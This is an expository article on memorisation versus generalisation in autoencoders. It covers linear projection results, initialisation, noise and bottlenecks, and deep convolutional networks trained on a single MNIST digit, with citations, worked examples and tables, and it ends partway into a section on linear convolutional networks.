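# When autoencoders memorise small training sets and when they generalise

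## Autoencoders, small training sets and what counts as memorisation

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns an input, such as an image of d pixel values, into a vector of k numbers called the code, and its decoder turns the code into an output the same size as the input. Engineers usually want the code rather than the output, since they already have the input. The code may compress the data or make it easier to classify with only a few labels. Autoencoders date back to the 1980s and are now used for compression and for finding faulty parts in industrial inspection. A version that removes noise is central to many image generators.

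An autoencoder trained on a small dataset may still generalise, meaning it learns the regularities behind the data and handles new inputs from the same source well, or it may memorise, meaning it stores the particular samples it saw. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because researchers measure memorisation in at least five ways, which do not always agree.

### The network and its main variants

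MIT's *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)*, a chapter of introductory course notes, describes the standard way to train an encoder g and a decoder h. Gradient descent adjusts their weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference ‖h(g(x)) − x‖² summed over the n training samples. If the code's dimension k equals the input's dimension d, both g and h can pass their input through unchanged, giving zero loss with no compression. Designers therefore usually make k smaller than d, which creates a bottleneck. For a linear encoder and decoder, the best solution has a closed form in which the code captures the k directions along which the training data vary most. These are the same directions that principal component analysis finds.

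A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted copy of x and learns to output the clean x. Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, start from pure noise and apply such a denoiser repeatedly at decreasing noise levels to produce an image. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and the loss includes a penalty that pulls those distributions towards a standard Gaussian. Decoding a random code drawn from that Gaussian then produces a new sample. A masked autoencoder receives an image with patches removed and learns to fill them in.

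### Few samples compared with what?

The position of a bead on a bent wire has three coordinates, so d = 3, but the distance along the wire is enough to locate the bead. The intrinsic dimension r of the bead's positions is therefore 1, and a code of width 1 could in principle specify each position exactly.

The intrinsic dimension of a set of photographs can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. If you double the radius of a ball around a point on a wire, it contains about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it contains about four times as many, and in r dimensions about 2^r times as many. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used an estimator based on this idea in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Depending on how many neighbours they included, they estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 pixel values each,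 and 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits in MNIST. Nobody knows the true dimension of real photographs, so they also tested the estimator on synthetic dog pictures from a generator with ten free inputs, and got values close to ten.

In a training set of 1,000 MNIST digits, each with 784 pixels, n is slightly larger than d and roughly a hundred times r. But a modest network with a million weights has a thousand parameters per sample, so it is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit all the training samples exactly. Whether 1,000 samples is "few" depends on whether n is compared with d, r or the number of parameters, and different experiments favour different comparisons.

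There is good evidence that the number of samples needed depends on the intrinsic dimension, r. Pope and colleagues tested this with classifiers rather than autoencoders, using synthetic images whose intrinsic dimension they could set. Raising it from 16 to 128 at a fixed image size increased the number of samples needed to reach a given test error, while enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side at a fixed intrinsic dimension made almost no difference. For diffusion models, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Wang and colleagues that the number of samples at which memorisation gives way to generalisation grows linearly with r. This is much slower than the exponential growth in classical theory for learning an arbitrary curved surface.

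Input dimension matters in other set-ups. Maillard and Goldt (2026) found in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* that two linear generators fitted to separate samples produce similar outputs only once n is comparable to d. But their data vary in all d directions, so r equals d and the result gives little reason to prefer d over r.

Memorisation also depends on the size of the model. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) reports that diffusion models tend to memorise when the network is much larger than the number of training samples. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) finds, on small photographs and pictures of churches, that the memorised share of the outputs falls as the training set grows, and that wider networks keep memorising at larger training set sizes.

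A fourth measure is how often each feature appears in the data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) used artificial data made of rare features. In a follow-up experiment published alongside it, small autoencoders learned the general features once each had occurred roughly ten times. For a feature present in one sample in a thousand, that means about 10,000 samples.

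These ratios also affect the test error, sometimes in unexpected ways. In double descent, the test error falls, rises to a peak, then falls again. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of training samples. The peak is typically near the point where the model can only just fit those samples. The same pattern can appear as n grows with the model held fixed, so over some range of n, more data increases the test error. A rising test error is therefore weak evidence that adding more parameters or data won't eventually lower it.

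### The constant map and the identity map

If the training set is a single image, two very different functions reproduce it perfectly. The constant map outputs the training image whatever the input, and the identity map outputs its input. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, placed these at opposite ends of a scale, calling the constant map memorisation and the identity map generalisation.

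A constant map cannot fit more than one sample, but similar forms of memorisation can. In the chapter *Autoencoders* of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville imagine an encoder powerful enough to map the i-th training sample to the number i, and a decoder that maps i back to the sample. The code is a single number that records only the sample's position in a list. They add that this exact scenario does not occur in practice, but it shows that a narrow bottleneck does not rule out memorisation.

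For denoising autoencoders the relative is the empirical denoiser, the function that minimises the training loss exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, write it as a weighted average of the training samples:

f(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where y is the noisy input and σ the noise level. When σ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the training sample closest to y. A diffusion model built from this function can only give back its training set.

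Neither the constant map nor the identity map yields a useful code. The constant map gives the same output for every input, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the encoder keeps different inputs apart. Under the identity map, the code can be the raw pixels or any reversible scrambling of them, so it need be no more useful than the pixels themselves. Yet the identity map has zero reconstruction error on any new image, whether of digits, shoes or television static, so low test error alone doesn't show that a network has learned any structure in its data.

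A bottleneck prevents an autoencoder from reproducing every point in the input space, but it can still reproduce every point in part of that space. Bouman and Heskes (2025) analyse the linear case in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the code is the average of the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs that average twice. The network reproduces every training point exactly, but also (1000, 1000), which is far from the training data. It maps (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The network has learned real structure, the line through the data, but not which part of that line the data occupy. By the same argument, any linear autoencoder at its optimum exactly reproduces every point on the flat k-dimensional surface it has fitted, however far that point is from the data.

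### Five measures of memorisation

Interpolation, which means that the network fits every training sample with almost zero error, is the easiest property to check. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) trained until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸ or below, and they object to the common use of interpolation and memorisation as synonyms. Their objection is reasonable, because the identity map interpolates every dataset without storing any of the samples.

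They instead require that the training samples be recoverable from the trained map alone. To recover a sample, they repeatedly feed the map's output back in as input and check whether the process settles on a training sample. A point that draws in nearby inputs in this way is called an attractor.

Researchers studying generative models more often measure how close the outputs come to the training samples. Maillard and Goldt take each generated sample, find the training sample that points in the most similar direction, and average the similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In their linear model without regularisation, the average is about √(2 ln n / n) for n training samples when d is very large, or 0.30 for 100 samples and 0.12 for 1,000.

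Closeness to the training data is an intuitive measure of memorisation, but it can mislead. A training image shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original in pixel-by-pixel distance, though any viewer would call it a copy. Distances between whole sets can mislead too. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which one set of generated points lies very close to the training points and another is a fresh draw from the same Gaussian, and a low overall distance to the training set does not distinguish the two.

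The leave-one-out score avoids comparing images altogether. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, define it as

log P(xᵢ | all samples) − log P(xᵢ | all samples except xᵢ),

where P is the probability that the model assigns, averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 10 means that having xᵢ in the training set made it about 22,000 times as probable. The score belongs to one sample at a time, whereas overfitting, the gap between training and test performance, is a property of the whole model. A network can memorise an isolated sample in one region and generalise perfectly well in another.

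Finally, one can look for training samples stored in the network's weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer denoising autoencoder with at least as many hidden units as training samples can settle at a solution in which individual units store rescaled copies of individual samples, provided the samples point in sufficiently different directions. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces appeared in the encoder's weights.

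These measures can give different results even with two training samples on the number line, −1 and 1. The table below compares three maps, the last of which is the empirical denoiser for these samples at σ = 0.5.

| Map | Error on the training samples | Output after one pass from 0.5 | Output after many passes from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f(x) = (3x − x³)/2 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
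| f(x) = tanh(4x) | 0.0007 | 0.96 | 0.9993 |

By the interpolation criterion, the first two maps memorise equally. By recoverability, only the second does, because repeated passes take 0.5 to the sample at 1, while the identity map leaves it at 0.5. Judged by closeness after a single pass, the third map memorises most, even though it is the only one that does not fit its samples exactly. These criteria can also disagree on real networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' autoencoder seemed to copy unseen digits faithfully in one pass, but returned a training digit after repeated passes.

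### Testing the code

Those measures don't show whether the code is useful for another task. To test that, researchers usually freeze the encoder and use its codes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen codes; if it does well, the classes are already largely linearly separable in code space. A nearest-neighbour test needs no training and labels each new sample according to the labelled samples with the most similar codes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used a variant in which every labelled sample votes in proportion to its similarity to the new one. A layer that acts as the identity map should then score about as well as raw pixels, and a constant layer should score near chance. A low score doesn't prove that a layer has lost the relevant information, because the layer may retain information that such a simple classifier cannot use.

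Balestriero and LeCun (2024) show in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that the quality of an autoencoder's code depends only loosely on the quality of its reconstructions. They trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In each pair, one learned only to reconstruct, while the other also had a classifier attached to its code during training. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on both training and test images had classification accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90%.

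Their explanation is that minimising squared error favours the features that account for most of the variation in pixel values, which are often not the ones that distinguish one object from another. On a dataset of small photographs, a classifier given only the directions carrying 90% of the pixel variance reached 45% accuracy. Given only the lowest-variance directions, which together carried 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. The comparison between the two autoencoders shows that we cannot tell from the reconstruction error which code we have. It does not show that training on reconstruction alone would ever find the better code, because the autoencoder that found it had the help of labels.

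Fine-tuning can compensate for a weak code because it also updates the encoder's weights on the labelled task. Balestriero and LeCun report that masked autoencoders reach 70% accuracy on ImageNet without fine-tuning and 84% with it. The higher figure partly reflects what the encoder learned from the labels, so it is a poor measure of what the original code contained.

Unlike the other uses, anomaly detection needs the autoencoder to reconstruct abnormal inputs badly. The engineer trains it on normal samples only and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of a defect. The identity map would miss every defect, and the network fitted to the diagonal would accept (1000, 1000) with an error no larger than for its own training data. An autoencoder that could reproduce only its training samples would instead flag sound parts just because they were new.

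## A linear autoencoder trained on fewer samples than dimensions

A linear autoencoder without a bottleneck is a single d × d matrix A that multiplies the input. With fewer samples than dimensions, infinitely many matrices reproduce every training sample exactly, including the identity matrix. They all have zero training loss, so the matrix that training finds depends on how the training proceeds. For gradient descent, we can derive this matrix in a few lines of algebra.

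### Gradient descent from zero

The loss is half the sum of ‖Ax − x‖² over the training samples. Let S be the sum of x xᵀ over the same samples, I the identity matrix and η the step size. Each step replaces A with A + η(I − A)S. The difference I − A is easier to follow, because each step just multiplies it by I − ηS. If A starts at zero, the difference starts at I, and after t steps

A_t = I − (I − ηS)^t.

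*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives this derivation and its limit. An eigenvector of S is a direction that S only rescales, by some factor λ. After t steps, A_t multiplies that direction by 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t. If λ is positive and the step size η is small enough, this multiplier tends to 1 as t grows. If λ is zero, which happens when every sample is at right angles to the direction, the multiplier stays at 0. A_t therefore converges to the matrix P that projects onto the span of the training samples, which is the set of all their weighted sums. P is also the minimum-norm solution, meaning that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the matrices that fit the samples.

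Suppose the only training sample is (1, 2, 2), whose squared length is 9, and the test input is (2, 0, 1). Their inner product is 4, so the output is (4/9)(1, 2, 2), or about (0.44, 0.89, 0.89), and the squared error is 29/9, about 3.22. Every input comes out as a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The input (2, −1, 0), which is at right angles to the sample, comes out as zero.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this projection as memorisation. By the closeness measure they are clearly right for one sample: Maillard and Goldt find that the similarity between the outputs of their linear generator and the training data is exactly 1 when n = 1. The recoverability test gives the label less support. Applying P a second time changes nothing, so every point on the line through (1, 2, 2) stays where it is, and the sample's direction can be recovered from the outputs but its length cannot. With two samples,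 only the plane containing them can be recovered. Any other two independent vectors in that plane would have produced the same P, so no procedure could recover the original pair from it.

### When the span is the right answer

Now suppose that the data lie, without noise, on an r-dimensional subspace through the origin. In the example, let this subspace be the plane containing (1, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 1), and add the second vector to the training set. P now reproduces every point of the plane exactly, including (0, 4, 3), which differs from both training samples but equals twice the first minus the second.

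The same holds in any dimension. Once the training set includes r linearly independent samples from an r-dimensional subspace, they span it, and the network reconstructs every new point from the same source with zero error. For r = 10 and d = 784, ten such samples are enough. With n < r samples, and data that vary equally in all r directions, the network loses a share 1 − n/r of a new point's squared length on average, regardless of the input dimension d.

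So memorising the span of the training samples can be the same as generalising. Gradient descent finds the same kind of matrix before and after the r-th independent sample, and only the matrix's relation to the data source changes.

This depends on the data lying in a flat subspace. Three positions of the bead on the bent wire will usually span all three dimensions of space, although the wire's intrinsic dimension is only 1. P is then the identity matrix, so the network reproduces every point in space, whether or not it lies on the wire. The number of samples a linear network needs depends on the dimension of the data's span, which for curved data can be far above the intrinsic dimension.

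### Large initial weights

If training starts from a matrix A₀ instead of zero, the same algebra gives the limit

P + A₀(I − P).

Training removes the effect of the starting weights within the span of the training samples but leaves it unchanged in directions orthogonal to that span, because every gradient step is built from training samples and has no component in those directions. If A₀ = I, the loss is already zero and the network stays at the identity map. The same single sample and loss can therefore lead to a projection or to the identity, depending on the starting weights.

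Random starting weights give a less useful result than either. The part of (2, 0, 1) outside the span has squared length 3.22. If the entries of A₀ are independent with mean zero and variance v, the expected squared error is 3.22 × (1 + 3v). In d dimensions, it is the squared length of the part outside the span times (1 + dv). A variance of 0.01 therefore adds 3% to the error in three dimensions but doubles it in a hundred. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the result as noisy memorisation. They saw something similar in nonlinear convolutional networks, where a common initialisation scheme with larger starting outputs gave noisier copies of the training images.

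Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes the leftover part. In the one-matrix case with penalty strength μ, each step multiplies the off-span component by 1 − ημ, so it shrinks towards zero. The component inside the span also shrinks slightly. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for deep linear networks that recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has dimensions, a task closely related to autoencoding. The network first fits the data quickly, then slowly stops responding to directions outside the signal's subspace. With noisy test measurements, the error grows roughly with √r if the network is trained with weight decay and with √d if it is trained without it. Both networks fit the training data well, so the difference doesn't show up in the training loss.

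### Noise and the bottleneck

Memorising and generalising differ when the training samples are noisy. If each sample is a point of the subspace plus independent noise in all d directions, n samples span n dimensions rather than r, and the extra dimensions come from the noise. P keeps an average share n/d of the noise in a new input, and all of it when n = d. More data therefore makes this network worse at removing noise from its inputs, even as its error in reproducing those noisy inputs falls to zero.

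A bottleneck narrower than n prevents this, because the best linear autoencoder then keeps only the top k principal directions of the training data. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) derives this result from a 1936 theorem by Eckart and Young. If the signal has much more variance than the noise and k = r, the autoencoder removes most of the noise. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the result for k = 1 and notes that it holds for any distribution, including the empirical one. A network trained on a small set therefore learns the principal directions of those samples, which approach those of the source only as n grows.

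The theorem fixes the subspace but not the code, because, as *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* explains, the encoder can mix the k coordinates with any invertible matrix if the decoder undoes the mixing. A penalty on the squared weights removes most of this freedom and makes the decoder align with the individual principal directions. A linear probe fitted without a penalty would do equally well on all the mixed codes, but a nearest-neighbour test might not, since mixing can change the distances between codes.

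No choice of code helps if the useful structure does not affect the variances. The 2026 model includes such a hidden direction, and a linear autoencoder learns nothing about it from any number of samples.

At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, adding samples can make a linear denoising autoencoder much worse as n approaches d. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) derives the test error of a two-layer linear denoising autoencoder with n < d and clean data on a low-dimensional subspace. The error is the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is the error the network would make on clean inputs, and it falls as k rises towards r. The variance comes from noise in the new input. It rises with k and contains the factor c/(c − 1), where c = d/n. This factor is about 1.1 when d is ten times n, 2 when d is twice n, and 11 when d is 1.1 times n.

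The peak comes from inverting the matrix of noisy training inputs. When n is close to d, that matrix has almost no variance in some directions, and the inverse magnifies any new noise along them. The denoiser's bottleneck doesn't remove those directions, as principal component analysis would, because it selects among directions of the clean output. Ham and colleagues therefore find the peak even when k is too small for the network to fit its training set. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a plain linear autoencoder has no such peak.

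A skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output, flattens the peak in Ham and colleagues' model. I don't think this solves the problem, because the largest term in their formula is the test noise multiplied by 1 − k/d. A narrow network with a skip connection therefore removes very little of the noise.

### Stopping early

The factor 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t also describes how much of each direction the network has learned at step t, before convergence. Here λ is the sum of the squared components of the training samples along a direction, so directions with high variance have large λ. The table shows the factor for three directions with η = 0.1.

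| Steps | λ = 5 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 |

A direction takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to learn. Stopping after 10 steps keeps almost all of the first direction and almost none of the third, much like a bottleneck with a gradual cutoff. This helps if the third direction is mostly noise. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, found that early stopping, regularisation and data whose variance falls steeply from one direction to the next all help prevent overfitting in linear denoisers.

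When noiseless data lie on a subspace, stopping training early only adds error. It can also discard information a classifier needs. Balestriero and LeCun found that low-variance directions of small photographs can be better for telling objects apart than high-variance ones.

Early stopping also does not prevent memorisation, in the sense of projection onto the span of the training samples. With one training sample and weights that start at zero, the output is a multiple of that sample from the first step onwards, and further training changes only the multiple.

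### Extra linear layers and the rank of the code

A stack of linear layers can represent only what a single linear layer can, but gradient descent trains them differently. Suppose the gain along one direction is the product of eight weights, all equal to w. The gradient for each weight then contains a factor w⁷, which is 1 for w = 1 and about 0.008 for w = 0.5. The gain therefore grows quickly along strong directions and hardly changes along weak ones, so depth increases the bias toward strong directions that early stopping relies on.

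*Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder* (Jing, Zbontar and LeCun, 2020) used this to reduce the number of dimensions that codes occupy without fixing that number in advance. Jing and colleagues inserted square linear layers between a nonlinear encoder and decoder, trained everything together, and multiplied the extra layers into the encoder afterwards. They tested the method on pictures of coloured squares and circles with seven degrees of freedom: three for colour, two for position, and one each for size and shape. With a code of width 32 and two extra layers, the codes occupied close to seven dimensions. With ordinary penalties on the code, they occupied many more.

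On MNIST, with a code of width 128, the rank fell from 70 with two extra layers to 39 with four, 8 with eight and 4 with twelve. The starting weights affected the rank here too. With eight extra layers, doubling their initial variance raised the rank from 8 to 43, and quadrupling it raised the rank to 66. The extra layers reduced the rank less when they were frozen at their random values, and did not reduce it when there were nonlinearities between them. This is good evidence that the reduction comes from training linear layers and not from added depth as such.

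They tested the codes by freezing each encoder and training a small two-layer classifier on MNIST labels. The table gives the percentage of errors, with a network trained entirely on the labels for comparison.

| Labelled images | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Rank-minimising autoencoder | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.4 | 21.8 | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| 100 | 30.2 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |
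| 1,000 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 60,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The low-rank code helps a lot when labels are scarce but is no better than the plain autoencoder when they are plentiful. But the encoders had trained on all 60,000 images, so only the labels were scarce. Jing and colleagues also used accuracy on a validation set to choose when to stop training the classifier, which requires more labels. We can't tell from this experiment whether extra linear layers help an encoder trained on only a hundred images.

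The lowest rank is not always best. On MNIST, the samples generated from the codes were best with four extra layers, at rank 39, and worst with twelve, at rank 4. The number of layers therefore needs tuning, as the code width did. *Reduced Representations of Rayleigh-Bénard Flows via Autoencoders* (2024) applies the same idea to simulated fluids heated from below, and uses the number of nonzero singular values of the codes to decide how many dimensions to keep.

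### One nonlinear layer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues extend the projection result to a network that computes φ(Ax), where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Their theorem covers n < d and weights that start at zero. It also needs three conditions:

- Every coordinate of every sample lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- For each coordinate, the samples are either all below φ(0) or all above it.
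- Over the range that training uses, φ is monotonic and curves in one direction only, in a way that the sigmoid and tanh functions satisfy.

The second condition is restrictive for raw images. The sigmoid has φ(0) = 0.5, so no pixel may be below 0.5 in one image and above it in another. Rescaling the pixel values to lie below 0.5 fixes this. The proof also uses a separate step size for each sample, adjusted as training proceeds. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is unnecessary, since a constant step size gave the same result in their experiments.

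Under these conditions, training converges to the smallest matrix A that satisfies Ax = φ⁻¹(x) for every training sample x. The output for any input is then φ applied to a weighted sum of the vectors φ⁻¹(x), and the set of all such outputs is called the nonlinear span. With a sigmoid and a single training image, every output is that image at some contrast. A pixel of value 0.2 comes out as 0.33 if the linear theory would return half the training image, and as 0.06 if it would return twice the image. An input at right angles to the training image gives uniform grey.

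When data lie on a flat subspace, a linear autoencoder that memorises the span of its training images can also reconstruct new ones. A sigmoid network still memorises a span, but not the one these data lie in. For example, if a pixel is 0.1 in one training image and 0.4 in another, a linear network given the average of the two images would return 0.25 for that pixel, but the sigmoid network returns about 0.21.

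### A lower bound on the error

More samples cannot compensate for a code that is too narrow. Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Lower Bound on the Generalization Error of Autoencoders*, put a number on this for sigmoid networks with inputs between 0 and 1, in work they also presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. For every s ≥ 0, the expected squared error on new data is at least

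(d / 2πe) · e^(2h/d) · (s / (s + ¼))^(k/d) − 2K√(kds).

Here h is the differential entropy of the data, a measure of how spread out they are, and K limits how fast the decoder's output can change with the code. The variable s is the variance of hypothetical noise that the proof adds to the code, and the s that makes the expression largest gives the strongest bound.

The bound does not include the number of training samples n. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues state that it holds even with infinite data and perfect optimisation. Samples matter only in practice, because one usually has to estimate h from them.

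If h is finite and K is at least about 0.083, the bound is positive exactly when k is less than d/2. Data on a lower-dimensional surface have an entropy of minus infinity, so the basic bound is useless for them. A second version of the bound replaces d with the number of coordinates that determine all the others, which is r for a flat subspace. This fits the linear case, where a code of width r can give zero error.

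The bound is also loose. For data spread uniformly over a 100-dimensional cube, networks trained on 5,000 samples had errors of 8.34 with k = 1, 6.72 with k = 20 and 4.29 with k = 48. The corresponding bounds were 5.49, 2.20 and 0.002. The measured errors are close to (100 − k)/12, the error of the best linear projection of the same width. The sigmoid networks therefore did almost no better than principal component analysis, as expected for data with no structure to find.

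With few samples, the bound can also detect overfitting without a validation set, because a training error below it proves that the network will do worse on new data. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tried this on 500 MNIST digits with k = 60, and on 50 points from the uniform cube with k = 2. However, the bound is so loose that a network can overfit badly while its training error stays above it.

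## Networks trained to reproduce a single image

The linear autoencoder in the previous section ignores the layout of an image. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would only reorder its output pixels. A convolutional network uses the layout, which can change what it learns from a single picture. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues trained many networks on one picture each. Some learned to copy almost any input, and others to output the training picture whatever the input.

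### One handwritten 7

The training set was a single 28 × 28 pixel MNIST image of a 7. Zhang and colleagues ran two million steps of gradient descent on the mean squared error, without weight decay. None of the networks had a bottleneck, and every type could represent the identity map with suitable weights.

The experiments compared two kinds of network. In a fully connected network, each unit receives every value from the layer before. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image. These networks used 128 filters of 5 × 5 pixels per layer. Each output value depends only on a nearby patch (locality), and the same weights apply at every position (weight sharing). Most of the networks had ReLUs between layers, which replace negative values with zero.

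Zhang and colleagues tested each network on mixtures of random pixels and the training digit, a 7, in varying proportions. They scored it by how strongly its output correlated with the input, to test for the identity map, and with the 7, to test for the constant map. Only inputs unlike the 7 distinguish the two maps. Correlation also measures blur poorly, so the scores need checking against the output images.

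### Fully connected networks

For a single linear layer, the first theorem in *Identity Crisis* is the one-sample case of the formula P + A₀(I − P) from the previous section. The network reproduces the component of an input along the training image and applies its random starting weights to the rest. Digits that resemble the 7 come out looking like it, and unrelated pictures come out as white noise, so the network has learned neither the constant map nor the identity.

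Extra layers push fully connected networks towards the constant map, even without ReLUs. A six-layer linear network mostly returned the 7 it was trained on, much like a six-layer ReLU network. Depth mattered more than the number of weights. A linear network with three hidden layers and 2.5 million weights differed more from the single-layer network than did a linear network with one wide hidden layer and 3.2 million weights.

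An experiment with two-layer ReLU networks helps to explain the change. As in the single linear layer, the first layer's response to an input at right angles to the training image depends only on its random starting weights. If the second layer is also random and fixed, the output is noise. But if training also adjusts the second layer, that layer learns to turn the first layer's random features into a 7. The output then need not be random, and in the experiment the outputs were biased towards the 7.

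Skip connections around every two layers strongly biased fully connected networks towards learning the identity function, but the copies became noisier as the number of layers grew.

### One image as hundreds of examples

A convolutional filter has to give the right answer at every position, so one image provides many training examples. Take a row of four pixels, (1, 2, 4, 3), with zeros beyond both ends, and a filter with three weights a, b and c. Reproducing the first three pixels requires

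- 0a + 1b + 2c = 1
- 1a + 2b + 4c = 2
- 2a + 4b + 3c = 4

The only solution is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, which copies the middle pixel of each patch. This filter is the identity map on rows of pixels of any length. A fully connected layer would have 16 weights constrained by only four equations, so it could map other inputs to almost anything.

The second theorem in *Identity Crisis* extends this to a single convolutional layer trained on a real image. The layer's error on a new image depends on the part of each new patch that lies outside the span of the training image's patches. If those patches span the whole patch space, the error is zero for any input. A 28 × 28 image provides 784 patches, which is plenty to determine the 25 weights of a 5 × 5 filter. A 57 × 57 filter has 3,249 weights, so the same image leaves at least 2,465 directions undetermined.

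Experiments with five-layer networks agree with the theorem, although it covers only one layer. As Zhang and colleagues enlarged the filters from 5 × 5 to 57 × 57, the outputs became blurrier, and the largest filters strongly biased the networks towards the constant map. These networks still shared their weights across positions, so weight sharing without locality did not prevent this bias.

### How depth changes the result

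Stacking layers also enlarges the patch of the input that each output pixel can depend on. With 5 × 5 filters and L layers, this patch is a square 4L + 1 pixels wide.

| Layers | Width of the patch seen by each output pixel | Output for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | A fairly accurate copy, with flaws at the boundaries |
| 7 | 29 | An approximate copy |
| 14 | 57 | Mainly the edges of shapes in the input |
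| 20 | 81 | The training digit |

The abstract of *Identity Crisis* gives 10 layers as the limit for generalising from one example, while the body describes networks of up to five layers as fairly accurate. The copies get worse gradually as depth increases, so the limit depends on how good a copy has to be, and five is a safer figure than 10 for a good one. Networks switch from edge detection to the constant map at about 15 layers. The same sequence appeared when the training digit was a 3 or a 0, and shallow and deep networks differed in the same way on small colour photographs.

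Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to a bias in each architecture, since the loss favours neither map. This is only part of the explanation for the shallowest networks, because a five-layer network cannot learn the constant map. Given a blank input, the central 8 × 8 output pixels all depend on identical patches and must have the same value, so the network cannot draw a 7 there. A network needs at least seven layers for every output pixel's receptive field to reach the boundary, which makes it possible to determine the pixel's position.

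The 20-layer network appears to use the boundary in this way. Its last several layers grow the 7 inwards from the edges, where the zero padding provides a cue to position. On larger test images, the pattern stays anchored to the corners. When Zhang and colleagues fed pictures directly into the upper half of the network, those ten layers began to construct a 7.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of what these networks learn. A five-layer network with 1,024 channels has 78.7 million weights and showed no sign of overfitting, while a 20-layer network with 128 channels has 7.4 million and learned the constant map. Widening the deeper network to 1,024 channels did not help. Five-layer networks with only three channels often lost the centre of a new image, probably because so few random filters can be poorly initialised. Smaller training images made deep networks more prone to the constant map,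 as one would expect if each pixel provides an example. The choice of optimiser also changed the outputs drastically, so the depths in the table apply to plain gradient descent with momentum.

### From one digit to 60,000

Deep networks trained on two or three digits still memorised them, and output mixtures of those digits when given new inputs. When trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits, even the deepest convolutional networks, with 24 layers, learned the identity map. The 20-layer network reproduced unfamiliar patterns reasonably well, though it was trained only on digits. Deep convolutional networks can therefore learn the identity map, but they need more data as depth increases.

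Fully connected networks trained on the same 60,000 digits reproduced new digits and blends of two digits, but not other patterns. A single linear layer behaves this way because the digits do not span all 784 pixel dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because their target is the identity map. The fully connected networks arguably did better if the aim is to learn what digits look like or to detect anomalies.

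### Information in the layers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the codes inside convolutional networks trained on the single 7. They passed MNIST through each network and, at every layer, classified test digits by the similarity-weighted vote described in the first section. In an untrained 20-layer network, the codes after the sixth layer were useless to this classifier, because random filters blur the image more at each layer.

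Training partly reversed the loss. In networks of moderate depth, the error rate rose through the early layers and fell again towards the output, so the middle layers still held information about the input in a form the vote could not use. In the 20-layer network, training slightly lowered the error rate in the first few layers, but the later layers did not recover the input.

The classifier is crude, but this is early evidence that memorising a training image can occur alongside poor codes. It provides little evidence about good codes, because the networks had no compressed code to assess.

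Vanishing gradients, training signals that fade on their way to the early layers, do not explain the results well. The early layers of the 20-layer network changed visibly during training, and the same architecture learned the identity map from 60,000 digits. Fully connected ReLU networks began to favour the constant map with only three hidden layers, and at that depth the weights of every layer changed.

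### How deep a linear network must be to memorise

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler studied the same question with linear convolutional networks in *Downsampling leads to Image Memorization in Convolutional Autoencoders* (2018). Their 2019 revision, which also contains the projection results of the previous section, proves that such networks need a minimum depth to memorise.

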